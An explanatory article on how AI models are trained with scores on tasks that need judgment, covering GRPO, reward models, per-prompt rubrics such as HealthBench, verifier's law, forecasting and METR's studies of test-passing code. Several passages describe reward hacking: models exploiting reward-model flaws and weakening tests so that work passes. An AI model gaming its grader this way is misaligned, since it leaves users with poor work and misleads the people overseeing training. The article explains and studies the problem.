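# How AI is graded on tasks that need judgment, and what the grading teaches it

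## How AI models are trained on grades

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. This makes it good at continuing text, but to make it good at a job, developers train it further on grades. They collect its answers to many requests, attach a score to each, and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The source of the scores heavily affects what the model learns.

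One user asks a model for a function that sorts a list of dates. Another, who has just started on iron tablets and has stomach cramps, asks the same model whether to stop taking them. For the sorting function, a trainer can write a few dozen test cases and run them on every attempt the model makes, even a million, and each attempt passes or fails. The reply about iron tablets can't be tested this way. A good one probably explains that iron often upsets the stomach and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. But two good replies may not share a single sentence, and a dangerous one can contain all the right words, so someone has to read the reply and assess it.

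The program that runs the tests is an automatic checker (many papers say "verifier"), and so is an answer key or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The patient's question is a judgment task, meaning a task whose result no program can reliably mark right or wrong. Judgment tasks are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 46% of the requests customers sent to OpenAI's early models asked for freely written text and 11% for brainstorming, while classification, extraction and questions about a supplied passage came to 8% together. Those requests predate coding agents, so the checkable share is surely larger now, but nobody has found an automatic checker for tasks such as writing a eulogy.

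A trainer could also skip the grading, write a good reply to the patient, and have the model imitate it. Developers do this too; Ouyang's team used about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations before any grading began. But a grader only has to recognize a good answer, not write one. The Chinese company DeepSeek also argued in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of a model for mathematics and code, that a model copying human solutions can get no better than those solutions.

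### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Training a model on scores is called reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero is a convenient example because its training was so simple. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The 16 answers differed because the model picks its words by probability. A program scored all 512 answers, and the training algorithm then slightly adjusted the model's internal numbers to make the pieces of text in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which came to about 5.3 million graded answers. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but whatever habits led to right answers became more common. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number that training tries to raise is called the reward.

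"Better" needs a point of comparison, since a score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. DeepSeek's researchers introduced a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, compares each answer with the average of the other attempts at the same question, its own score included:

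$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r_i* is the score of answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result, *A_i*, is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the sorting function pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

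The same arithmetic works on the patient's question. Four replies with grades of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 get advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The algorithm receives only these numbers, so a doctor's considered grade counts exactly as much as a careless one. If a grader is too generous to every reply by the same amount, subtracting the mean cancels the error. But a slight preference for long replies does a good deal of damage, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. In a group of two, grades of 0.70 and 0.71 produce the same advantages as grades of 0 and 1.

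In this basic form, the push also applies to the whole answer, so an irrelevant closing sentence in a good reply gets the same advantage as the correct dose. Such accidents should average out over many samples, which is one reason to draw a lot of them. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than its predecessors. The algorithm also limits how far the policy changes. It caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

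GRPO is now used well beyond mathematics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods in its main table, eight of which train with GRPO in its plain form.

### Three sources of the score

The simplest grader is an automatic checker. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model had to give its final answer to a math problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the answer. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward, for keeping the reasoning inside designated markers.

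Where no checker exists, trainers can learn the score from people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to do this without using too much human time, and tested it on video games and simulated robots. They showed contractors two clips of the robot's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. Records of such choices are called preference data. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each clip a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would pick one clip over the other, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts who will win. The reward model then graded the robot's behavior continuously, while people compared less than 1% of it.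 With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement nobody quite knew how to score with a formula.

The third source is a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted marks add up to the score. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, works like this. Even a one-line criterion needs a rule for interpreting it, and HealthBench's grading instructions include an example about the iron tablets. *MEDIC* (2024), a clinical evaluation framework since revised to include HealthBench, reprints these instructions. The sample criterion requires a reply to state that oral iron can cause unpleasant gastrointestinal effects, "such as" nausea, vomiting and constipation. Under the instructions, a reply that mentions only cramps still meets the criterion, because the listed symptoms are examples.

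Either a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, can apply a rubric. In training, the grader nearly has to be an AI judge because there are so many answers. The R1-Zero run produced 5.3 million, which would take one person about 44 working years to read at one minute each.

Of the three sources, those that cover more tasks are less reliable. A checker is hard to fool but covers few tasks. A reward model can cover anything people can compare, but it reduces all their reasons to one number. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview for practitioners, adds that a reward model can also end up rewarding side features such as length and formatting. A rubric lists the reasons so that someone can read and correct them, but its grades depend on who wrote the list and who applies it.

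### From preferences to rubrics

Ouyang and colleagues applied the 2017 method to language models on a large scale. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and collected their rankings of model answers to some 33,000 prompts. It trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers acknowledged that the training mostly reflected their own preferences and those of the contractors. New contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred the trained models at about the same rate, so the result did not just reflect the tastes of the original 40.

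No one can read through tens of thousands of preference choices and work out what standard they teach a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic raised this problem in *Constitutional AI* and instead wrote down about ten principles for harmless behavior, which they said they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. The model first answered provocative requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, then criticized its own answers using the principles and rewrote them. The researchers trained it on the rewrites. Next, an AI read pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used it to train the model further with reinforcement learning. They still used human labels for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained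 with human harmlessness labels.

This approach already used written criteria and an AI to apply them, as rubric training does. Wolfe points out that when the standard changes, developers can edit the list instead of collecting the data again. But the same principles applied to every prompt, so they covered harm in general and not the specifics of a request, such as iron tablets. They also still affected the policy only through the reward model. Shan and Shao mention Rule Based Rewards (2024) as a step beyond this, because it fed written rules for safe behavior directly into the reward.

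Meanwhile, automatic checkers had a major success in training DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The share of problems the model solved on the first try in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for this training because it had seen that, in long runs, the model being trained would exploit the reward model's flaws instead of solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking.

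The gains were uneven. DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate versions of R1, the full model that followed. One round of checker-based training raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%. On two tests of how well general answers please a reader, the same round raised the AlpacaEval score from 50.1 to 55.8 and lowered the ArenaHard score from 77.0 to 73.2. Both rose sharply only in the last stage, which added scores from reward models, reaching 87.6 and 92.3. Those increases probably overstate the improvement, because AI judges score both tests and DeepSeek had built its preference data by having another of its models compare answers in ArenaHard's own prompt format. DeepSeek used the reward models in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer led to reward hacking. It named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

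By early 2025 there was a training method that worked extremely well given a good score, but a large class of tasks had no such score. The proposal that caught on was to write a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones, then trained a model with GRPO on an AI judge's grades. They presented this as an extension of the existing method, since an automatic checker is a rubric with a single criterion. That is formally right, but it leaves out the main practical difference, which is that a test suite gives the same verdict every time and an AI judge may not.

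Shan and Shao describe the step from Constitutional AI to rubrics as a move from setting out what matters before anyone has seen the request to setting out what matters for that particular request. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the word "rubric" comes from schools, where teachers use rubrics to turn a sense of quality into criteria that two teachers can apply in the same way.

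Others quickly adopted the approach. *DR Tulu* (2025) applied per-question rubrics to agents that search the web and write long answers with citations. Large commercial developers followed, though much of the public detail is second-hand. According to a technical summary by the blogger syhya (2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and gave each general prompt its own rubric. Kili Technology, a company with a commercial interest in labeled data, reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaced the older kind of reward model for hard-to-check tasks with a model that grades using rubrics. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among models trained with explicit criteria. Writing rubrics has become routine enough to fit in a single prompt. In *MatrixReward* (2026), an AI sees a query with four ranked answers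 and must produce three to five short criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3.

### The same rubric as a test

Rubrics for single prompts were first used to test models, and they still are. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to measure how well models handle health conversations (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks.

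A grader's score on such a rubric can be reported as a test result or used as a reward in GRPO. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes both uses in one project, with 2,000 HealthBench conversations for training, 500 for tuning choices along the way, and 2,500 for the final test. Using separate conversations guards against a model scoring well by memorizing particular rubrics, but not against a flaw that the training and test grades share. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, one AI judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied both the training rewards and the later HealthBench scores, so any bias it had toward a certain style of answer could have raised both.

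## Deciding whether a task can be checked automatically

An AI judge costs money and makes mistakes, so developers use an automatic checker wherever they can. To write one, they have to state in advance what all correct answers have in common, in terms a computer can evaluate. The function that sorts dates is correct if its output contains the same dates as the input and each date is no earlier than the one before it. Nobody can state such a condition for the reply about iron tablets.

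### Verifier's law

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that AI will master the tasks that are easy to check, as long as they are solvable at all. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is loose, since nobody has a scale for either quantity, but Wei does name five properties that make a task verifiable:

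1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: a trainer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks real quality.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Tests for the sorting function have the first four properties, but they lack the fifth if each attempt only passes or fails. Wei points out that averaging over many problems turns passes and failures into a continuous score, but that average describes the model as a whole, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same problem.

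For an example of a judgment task, suppose a model has to review the business plan of a baker who wants a loan for a second shop. The bank and the baker may disagree about what makes a good review, because the bank mainly wants its loan repaid, while the baker may be willing to risk closing for a chance at ten shops. An experienced lender might need half an hour to read the plan and grade one review. At that rate, grading the answers from a single step of R1-Zero's training would take 256 hours. Hiring more lenders would speed this up, but a bank is unlikely to have thousands available.

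The lender's grades would also be noisy. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* suggests that the worst business plan an AI can produce may be one that is persuasive but seriously flawed, and a review can have the same fault. Waiting to see whether the shop survives doesn't remove the noise, since roadworks outside can ruin a shop with a sound plan. The review does best on the fifth property, because a lender who can't say whether a review deserves 0.6 or 0.7 can often say which of two reviews is more useful.

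A program can check in a second whether the business plan's figures add up. But if a trainer rewarded only that, the model would learn to find arithmetic errors and not how to do the rest of the job.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also says, a hard-to-verify benchmark would have struggled to become popular. That leaves few well-known tests on which AI could have shown success at hard-to-check work. DeepSeek's results with R1 are somewhat better evidence, since checker-based training improved its mathematics far more than its general answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly claims that AI improves quickly at verifiable tasks but lags at creative and strategic ones, where developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry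 over from other tasks. Some skills surely do carry over, so the law describes how easily developers can train a skill directly and doesn't set a limit on what models can do.

### Why tasks are hard to check

A hard-to-check task lacks Wei's properties, and the remedy depends on why. Sometimes nobody has settled what the task is. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that in real workplaces the goal may be unclear at the start and change along the way. If a manager asks for "something on the Leeds office", somebody has to ask what the document is for. A better grader won't help with that, but a trainer can reward the model for asking.

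A eulogy has a clear goal, but thousands of very different speeches would meet it, so scoring them by their resemblance to a single example would be a mistake. The grader needs criteria that any good eulogy meets, such as getting the family's names right, which a rubric can supply.

Competent people can also agree on the goal, read the same answer carefully and still disagree about it. The Mint opinion column *Shield yourself* gives the example of Pluto, which stopped being a planet in 2006 because astronomers in Prague voted on it. Observation could not have settled the question, which was how to define a planet. Better instructions to graders reduce careless disagreement, but not this kind. Developers then have to decide whose judgment counts, or collect several judgments and record how much they differ.

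The effort of checking is often the easiest obstacle to remove, because a good check exists and somebody only has to do the work. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. But checking can be made faster. An engineer who has just fixed a bug knows what a good fix involves and can grade a model's attempt quickly. If each grade takes 5% of the time the fix took, 20 grades take as long as one more fix.

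Checking is especially laborious when an AI agent has produced a folder of files instead of a short answer. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) examines 2,464 criteria for finance tasks and finds that even two criteria of the same type can require the grader to open different files. Converting the files to plain text is easier, but it erases things the grader needs to inspect. For instance, a spreadsheet might keep its figures but lose the formulas that produced them.

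Experts may also recognize good work without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before finding any sign to write down. Trainers can collect experts' choices instead of their rules, as with the simulated robot's backflip, but then there is no written standard for people to read.

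Graders still need tacit knowledge when the criteria are written down. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* reports that grading often takes domain knowledge that the criterion doesn't state, and predicts the same wherever people apply rubrics to open-ended work. The criterion "Assumes a reasonable growth rate," for example, is useful only if the grader knows what rate is reasonable for the business in question, such as a bakery.

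The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which he called the open texture of rules. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't decide whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. This differs from tacit knowledge, where an expert knows the answer but can't state the rule, because here the rule is stated and still doesn't settle the case. A criterion like "tells the patient when to see a doctor" has the same problem, since it's unclear whether "Get help if it gets worse" meets it.

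Adding more wording to a grading rule changes which cases are doubtful but doesn't eliminate them. HealthBench tells graders to treat a list after "such as" as examples, which settles one kind of doubt, but graders will find others. The practical remedy is to have someone interpret the rule in each doubtful case and give the decision to later graders as an example, much as courts do with precedent.

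None of these remedies helps much when the work is beyond the grader's ability. Ten people who can't follow a proof are little better at checking it than one, so this case needs methods that let a weaker grader supervise a stronger worker.

### When the outcome arrives later

Some answers are hard to check only because it's too early. Wei's example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Forecasting is the clearest case, because a forecaster states a probability and the event then happens or doesn't.

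A simple way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is *p*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error. It is zero when the forecaster states the true probability, so the rule rewards honest forecasts. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can reduce. For an event with a true probability of 70%, luck contributes 0.21, and a forecaster who says 90% adds only 0.04 to that. Forecasting does well on agreed truth, scale and graded reward, but it is slow, and a single question is so noisy that a fair comparison of two good forecasters takes many questions.

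The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters, using its own scale on which zero means the two sides did equally well. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93% of the time (p = 0.935), so the result is a tie. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that they trailed by only 1.25 points in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead.

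The best bots tied with the professionals as a team. Wilson adds that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Other comparisons favor AI more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares bots with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

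Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus questions are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable because the scored questions resolve within a few months, and a bot's skill on them may not extend to forecasting the next decade.

Developers avoid the wait by giving a bot a snapshot of the information available before some past event, letting it forecast, and scoring it at once against what happened. Hindustan Times describes startups rerunning the same questions with different instructions and data to see what would have worked. Human forecasters can't retry questions this way because they can't forget the outcome. The method fails if the model's training data includes the outcome, so the event has to be recent. The same article attributes much of the bots' progress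 to larger general models, so forecasting only partly supports the idea that a good check produces a good model.

The baker's business plan is harder to score this way. A trainer could score a forecast of whether the second shop will be open in three years. But the baker also wanted to know how to improve the plan, and if the improvement works, a correct warning that the original plan would fail will look like a bad forecast. The bank has another problem, because it never learns whether the plans it turned down would have succeeded.

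### Making a task checkable, and what gets lost

For many tasks, someone can do extra work in advance so that every later check takes little effort, which Wei calls front-loading. An answer key makes a competition problem easy to grade, and a good test suite lets people check code without reading it. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly, as with the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players would settle most answers, but someone would still have to look up the obscure ones.

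Another approach is to change the task. BrowseComp, a test of web research, uses questions whose answers may take hundreds of web pages to find but which a grader can quickly confirm. This works well for testing whether an agent can find things, but it doesn't test whether the agent can explain what it found, weigh conflicting sources or notice that the question was poor, all of which a client wants from a research report.

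The developer can also split the task and check the parts. For the business plan, a program can recompute the totals and confirm that the cited rent matches the lease, while a person judges whether anyone will buy the bread. But developers may then treat the automatic checks as a grade for the whole task. Software shows how much this matters, because its automatic checks are excellent and people also decide every day whether code is good enough to use.

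### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has compared these two standards twice. In open-source software, a contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Tests can show that the change works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project, because they will have to maintain it.

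METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, which came from the human solutions, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The sample was small, and METR's staff were reviewing code for other people's projects.

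The second study fixed both problems. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed their tests. They came from five models and addressed 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems with test suites. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written what.

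The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 changes, though all of them had been accepted before. METR treated 68% as the ceiling and rescaled the AI results, so that an acceptance rate of 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI changes was still 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. About half of the AI changes that passed their tests would not have been merged.

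Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so passing the tests didn't guarantee that the code worked. Valid fixes rarely failed the tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of those problems.

METR doesn't conclude that AI agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent got one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise after a reviewer's comments, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown. METR also found that scores on the tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' approval rates. When only the best model at each date is included, the difference falls to 4.1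 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Merging is an imperfect standard too. A maintainer may turn down good code because someone else has already fixed the bug. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that merge decisions alone don't reliably show what an agent can do. They collected 9,799 agent-written pull requests that people had reviewed, and inspected 717 cases manually. Still, the maintainers in METR's study caught real faults that the tests missed, and training a model only on the tests would not teach it to avoid those faults.

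### Rubrics for code

An AI judge could check for those faults if it knew what to look for. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent explores the project's code and then writes a rubric for each software problem. The rubric covers whether the change touches only what it should, does what the problem description asks, avoids cheating (such as by weakening the tests), and is likely to run. A separate AI judge then uses the rubric to give the change a score between 0 and 1, without running the code.

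The researchers tested this by having a model write 16 solutions to each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A grader picked the best one, and the benchmark's own hidden tests decided whether the pick was correct. They compared rubrics with several other ways of choosing, using solutions from two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3:

| How the solution was chosen | Correct, Qwen3-32B | Correct, Qwen3-Coder |
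|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an AI agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an AI agent's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| AI judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by an AI agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics captured roughly 60% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while tests written by the same AI model captured less than 40%. A test has to run without errors and tell good solutions from bad ones, and an AI-written test can fail at either. Measuring similarity to a single solution did poorly because a correct fix may look quite different from that solution. The agent's exploration of the code also mattered. *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that rubrics written from the problem description alone did 4.0 points worse with one model and 1.4 points worse with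 the other.

Because the hidden tests decided which picks were correct, these figures can't show whether rubrics catch what tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues examined that separately, in solutions that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on their rubrics. GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubrics' complaints as substantive, most often because the solution had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It classed the other 46% as being of little use, including demands for one particular fix when another would do. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so the 54% may be too high. A developer who replaced tests with such rubrics would catch some faults like those METR's maintainers found, but would also penalize a good deal of sound code. Where tests exist, it makes more sense to use both.

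### Is checking always easier than doing?

Checking work can be harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. People often hope to delegate work to AI that they couldn't do themselves but could check, and Turing's result is one objection to this.

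Defenders of checking reply that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If it's unclear whether a program halts, the customer can ask for a proof that it does, or for a different program that obviously halts. Similarly, a supplier can easily multiply two large primes, but it's very hard for a customer to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the supplier includes the factors, the customer can check this quickly. Trainers can also require a model to make its output easier to check, for example by giving a source for every claim.

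This reply is weaker when something is searching for answers that merely look right. Anyone competent can confirm a security hole once somebody points it out, but confirming that a program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack. A second AI can help by pointing out flaws, but when it stops finding them, the customer still doesn't know whether any remain. Everyday experience is a poor guide to how common such cases are, because people mostly hire others for work whose results they can judge, and they don't know about the flaws they miss.

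Training creates this kind of pressure without anyone intending it, because it reinforces answers that fool the grader as well as correct ones. The halting argument is therefore more relevant to a policy that gets millions of attempts at the same grader than to a single sorting function from an honest contractor, where it has little relevance.

### When the answers are too poor to check

A task may also look uncheckable because models are still bad at it. In August 2026 a researcher tested this idea by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper. In the experiment, a small image-recognition program has to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct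 reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, when most succeeded. Grading only whole attempts therefore makes the ability seem to appear all at once. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders, while GPT-4.1 and o3 produced nearly correct programs with subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners.

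A score out of 14 is more useful for training than a pass-or-fail verdict because it can separate a nearly correct program from one made mostly of placeholders, when pass-or-fail would give both a zero. The earliest attempts were so poor that even the 14 requirements would have barely distinguished them, so someone in 2023 could easily have concluded that the task was impossible to grade. The same requirements worked once the models improved.

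The study covers only one task, though, and a favorable one. The researcher could list the requirements because a published paper described the finished experiment. Better attempts won't supply such a description for a eulogy or make the bank and the baker want the same thing, and they can even make checking harder. The Straits Times notes that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate, and a lender will find the flaws in a weak model's business plan more easily than those in a strong model's.

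## Writing a rubric and turning it into a score

Unlike the debate experiment, most judgment tasks have no published description of the finished work, so someone has to decide what a good answer contains, word each rubric item so that a grader can mark it, and set how much it counts toward the score.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench

OpenAI followed these steps for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. It generated some of the conversations with AI and got others from people who were trying to make a model answer badly. Physicians then wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. Together, the physicians covered 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, according to a Stanford data scientist quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

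*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A reply earns 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and it loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The antibiotics item is a presence criterion, which a reply meets by containing something. A reply meets an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a dangerous dose, but HealthBench criteria treat these as faults that cost points when they appear. Agnoli's team used about 3,500 HealthBench questions to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Those questions had a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of the criteria were penalties.

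Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, groups the criteria by what they measure. About 39% measure completeness, 33% measure accuracy, and 16% measure attention to context, such as noticing that the user has left out something important. The rest measure communication and following instructions. In 3,671 of the conversations, the rubric also includes at least one of 34 standard criteria on which physicians strongly agreed.

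### Criteria that a grader can mark

For the question about iron tablets, the criterion "tells the patient when to see a doctor" is too vague to mark reliably. "Tells the patient to get urgent help for severe stomach pain or vomiting blood" is better because the rubric's author has already made the medical judgment, so even a grader who knows no medicine can mark it.

Gunjal and colleagues told the AI that wrote their rubrics that a non-expert should be able to apply each criterion without inferring anything or looking anything up. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, goes further by showing its AI judge only the reply and one criterion, not the task.

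A criterion should also test only one thing. One HealthBench criterion gives 8 points to a reply that recommends replacing a patient's missing clotting factor and gives a specific dose. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that their company's medical assistant recommended the treatment and discussed dosing but gave no specific dose, so it got no points. Two separate criteria would have given it credit for the recommendation.

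Writing at this level of detail takes a long time. For ProfBench, 38 specialists wrote 80 tasks, spending 10 to 20 hours on each. They wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria per task and had to justify each one and state its importance. Reviewers still found that 41.4% of the criteria needed improvement. The finished criteria also vary in precision. One finance criterion requires a reply to state that a breach of a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, which is easy to check. A style criterion says "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", which leaves almost everything to the grader's judgment.

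The easy way to deal with vague criteria is to delete them. For *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed 200 cases from HealthBench's consensus set and kept only criteria with a clinically meaningful boundary between pass and fail. They dropped subjective ones such as conciseness, and 8 cases had no criteria left. The remaining criteria probably give more consistent grades, but they no longer reward short answers, which do benefit a worried patient.

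### From marks to a score

Suppose a user writes that their father has sudden chest pain and asks what to do. The rubric for the reply has four items:

- gives the correct emergency action (5 points)
- asks what medication the father takes (3 points)
- uses plain language (2 points)
- invents a dose (penalty of 4 points)

The usual way to combine the marks is a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues word a penalty as something to avoid, so a reply earns the 4 points by not inventing a dose. The score is

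$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics use the same scale.

A reply that meets the first three criteria but invents a dose scores 10/14, or 0.71. A reply that lacks the emergency action but is otherwise faultless scores 9/14, or 0.64. If the author raises the penalty for inventing a dose to 8, the order reverses, with the first reply falling to 10/18, or 0.56, and the second rising to 13/18, or 0.72.

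These two replies differ only in the emergency action and the invented dose, so their order depends on which of those has the larger weight. With a penalty of exactly 5, they would tie. Whoever sets the weights makes a value judgment about which mistake is worse for the father, and training then applies that judgment to every reply.

To see the effect on training, suppose the model wrote these two replies in a group of four, along with a faultless one and one that uses plain language but gives no useful advice. GRPO turns their scores into these advantages:

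| Reply | Score, penalty 4 | Advantage | Score, penalty 8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 14/14 | +1.49 | 18/18 | +1.61 |
| Complete, but invents a dose | 10/14 | +0.09 | 10/18 | −0.84 |
| Lacks only the emergency action | 9/14 | −0.26 | 13/18 | +0.08 |
| Plain language, no useful advice | 6/14 | −1.31 | 10/18 | −0.84 |

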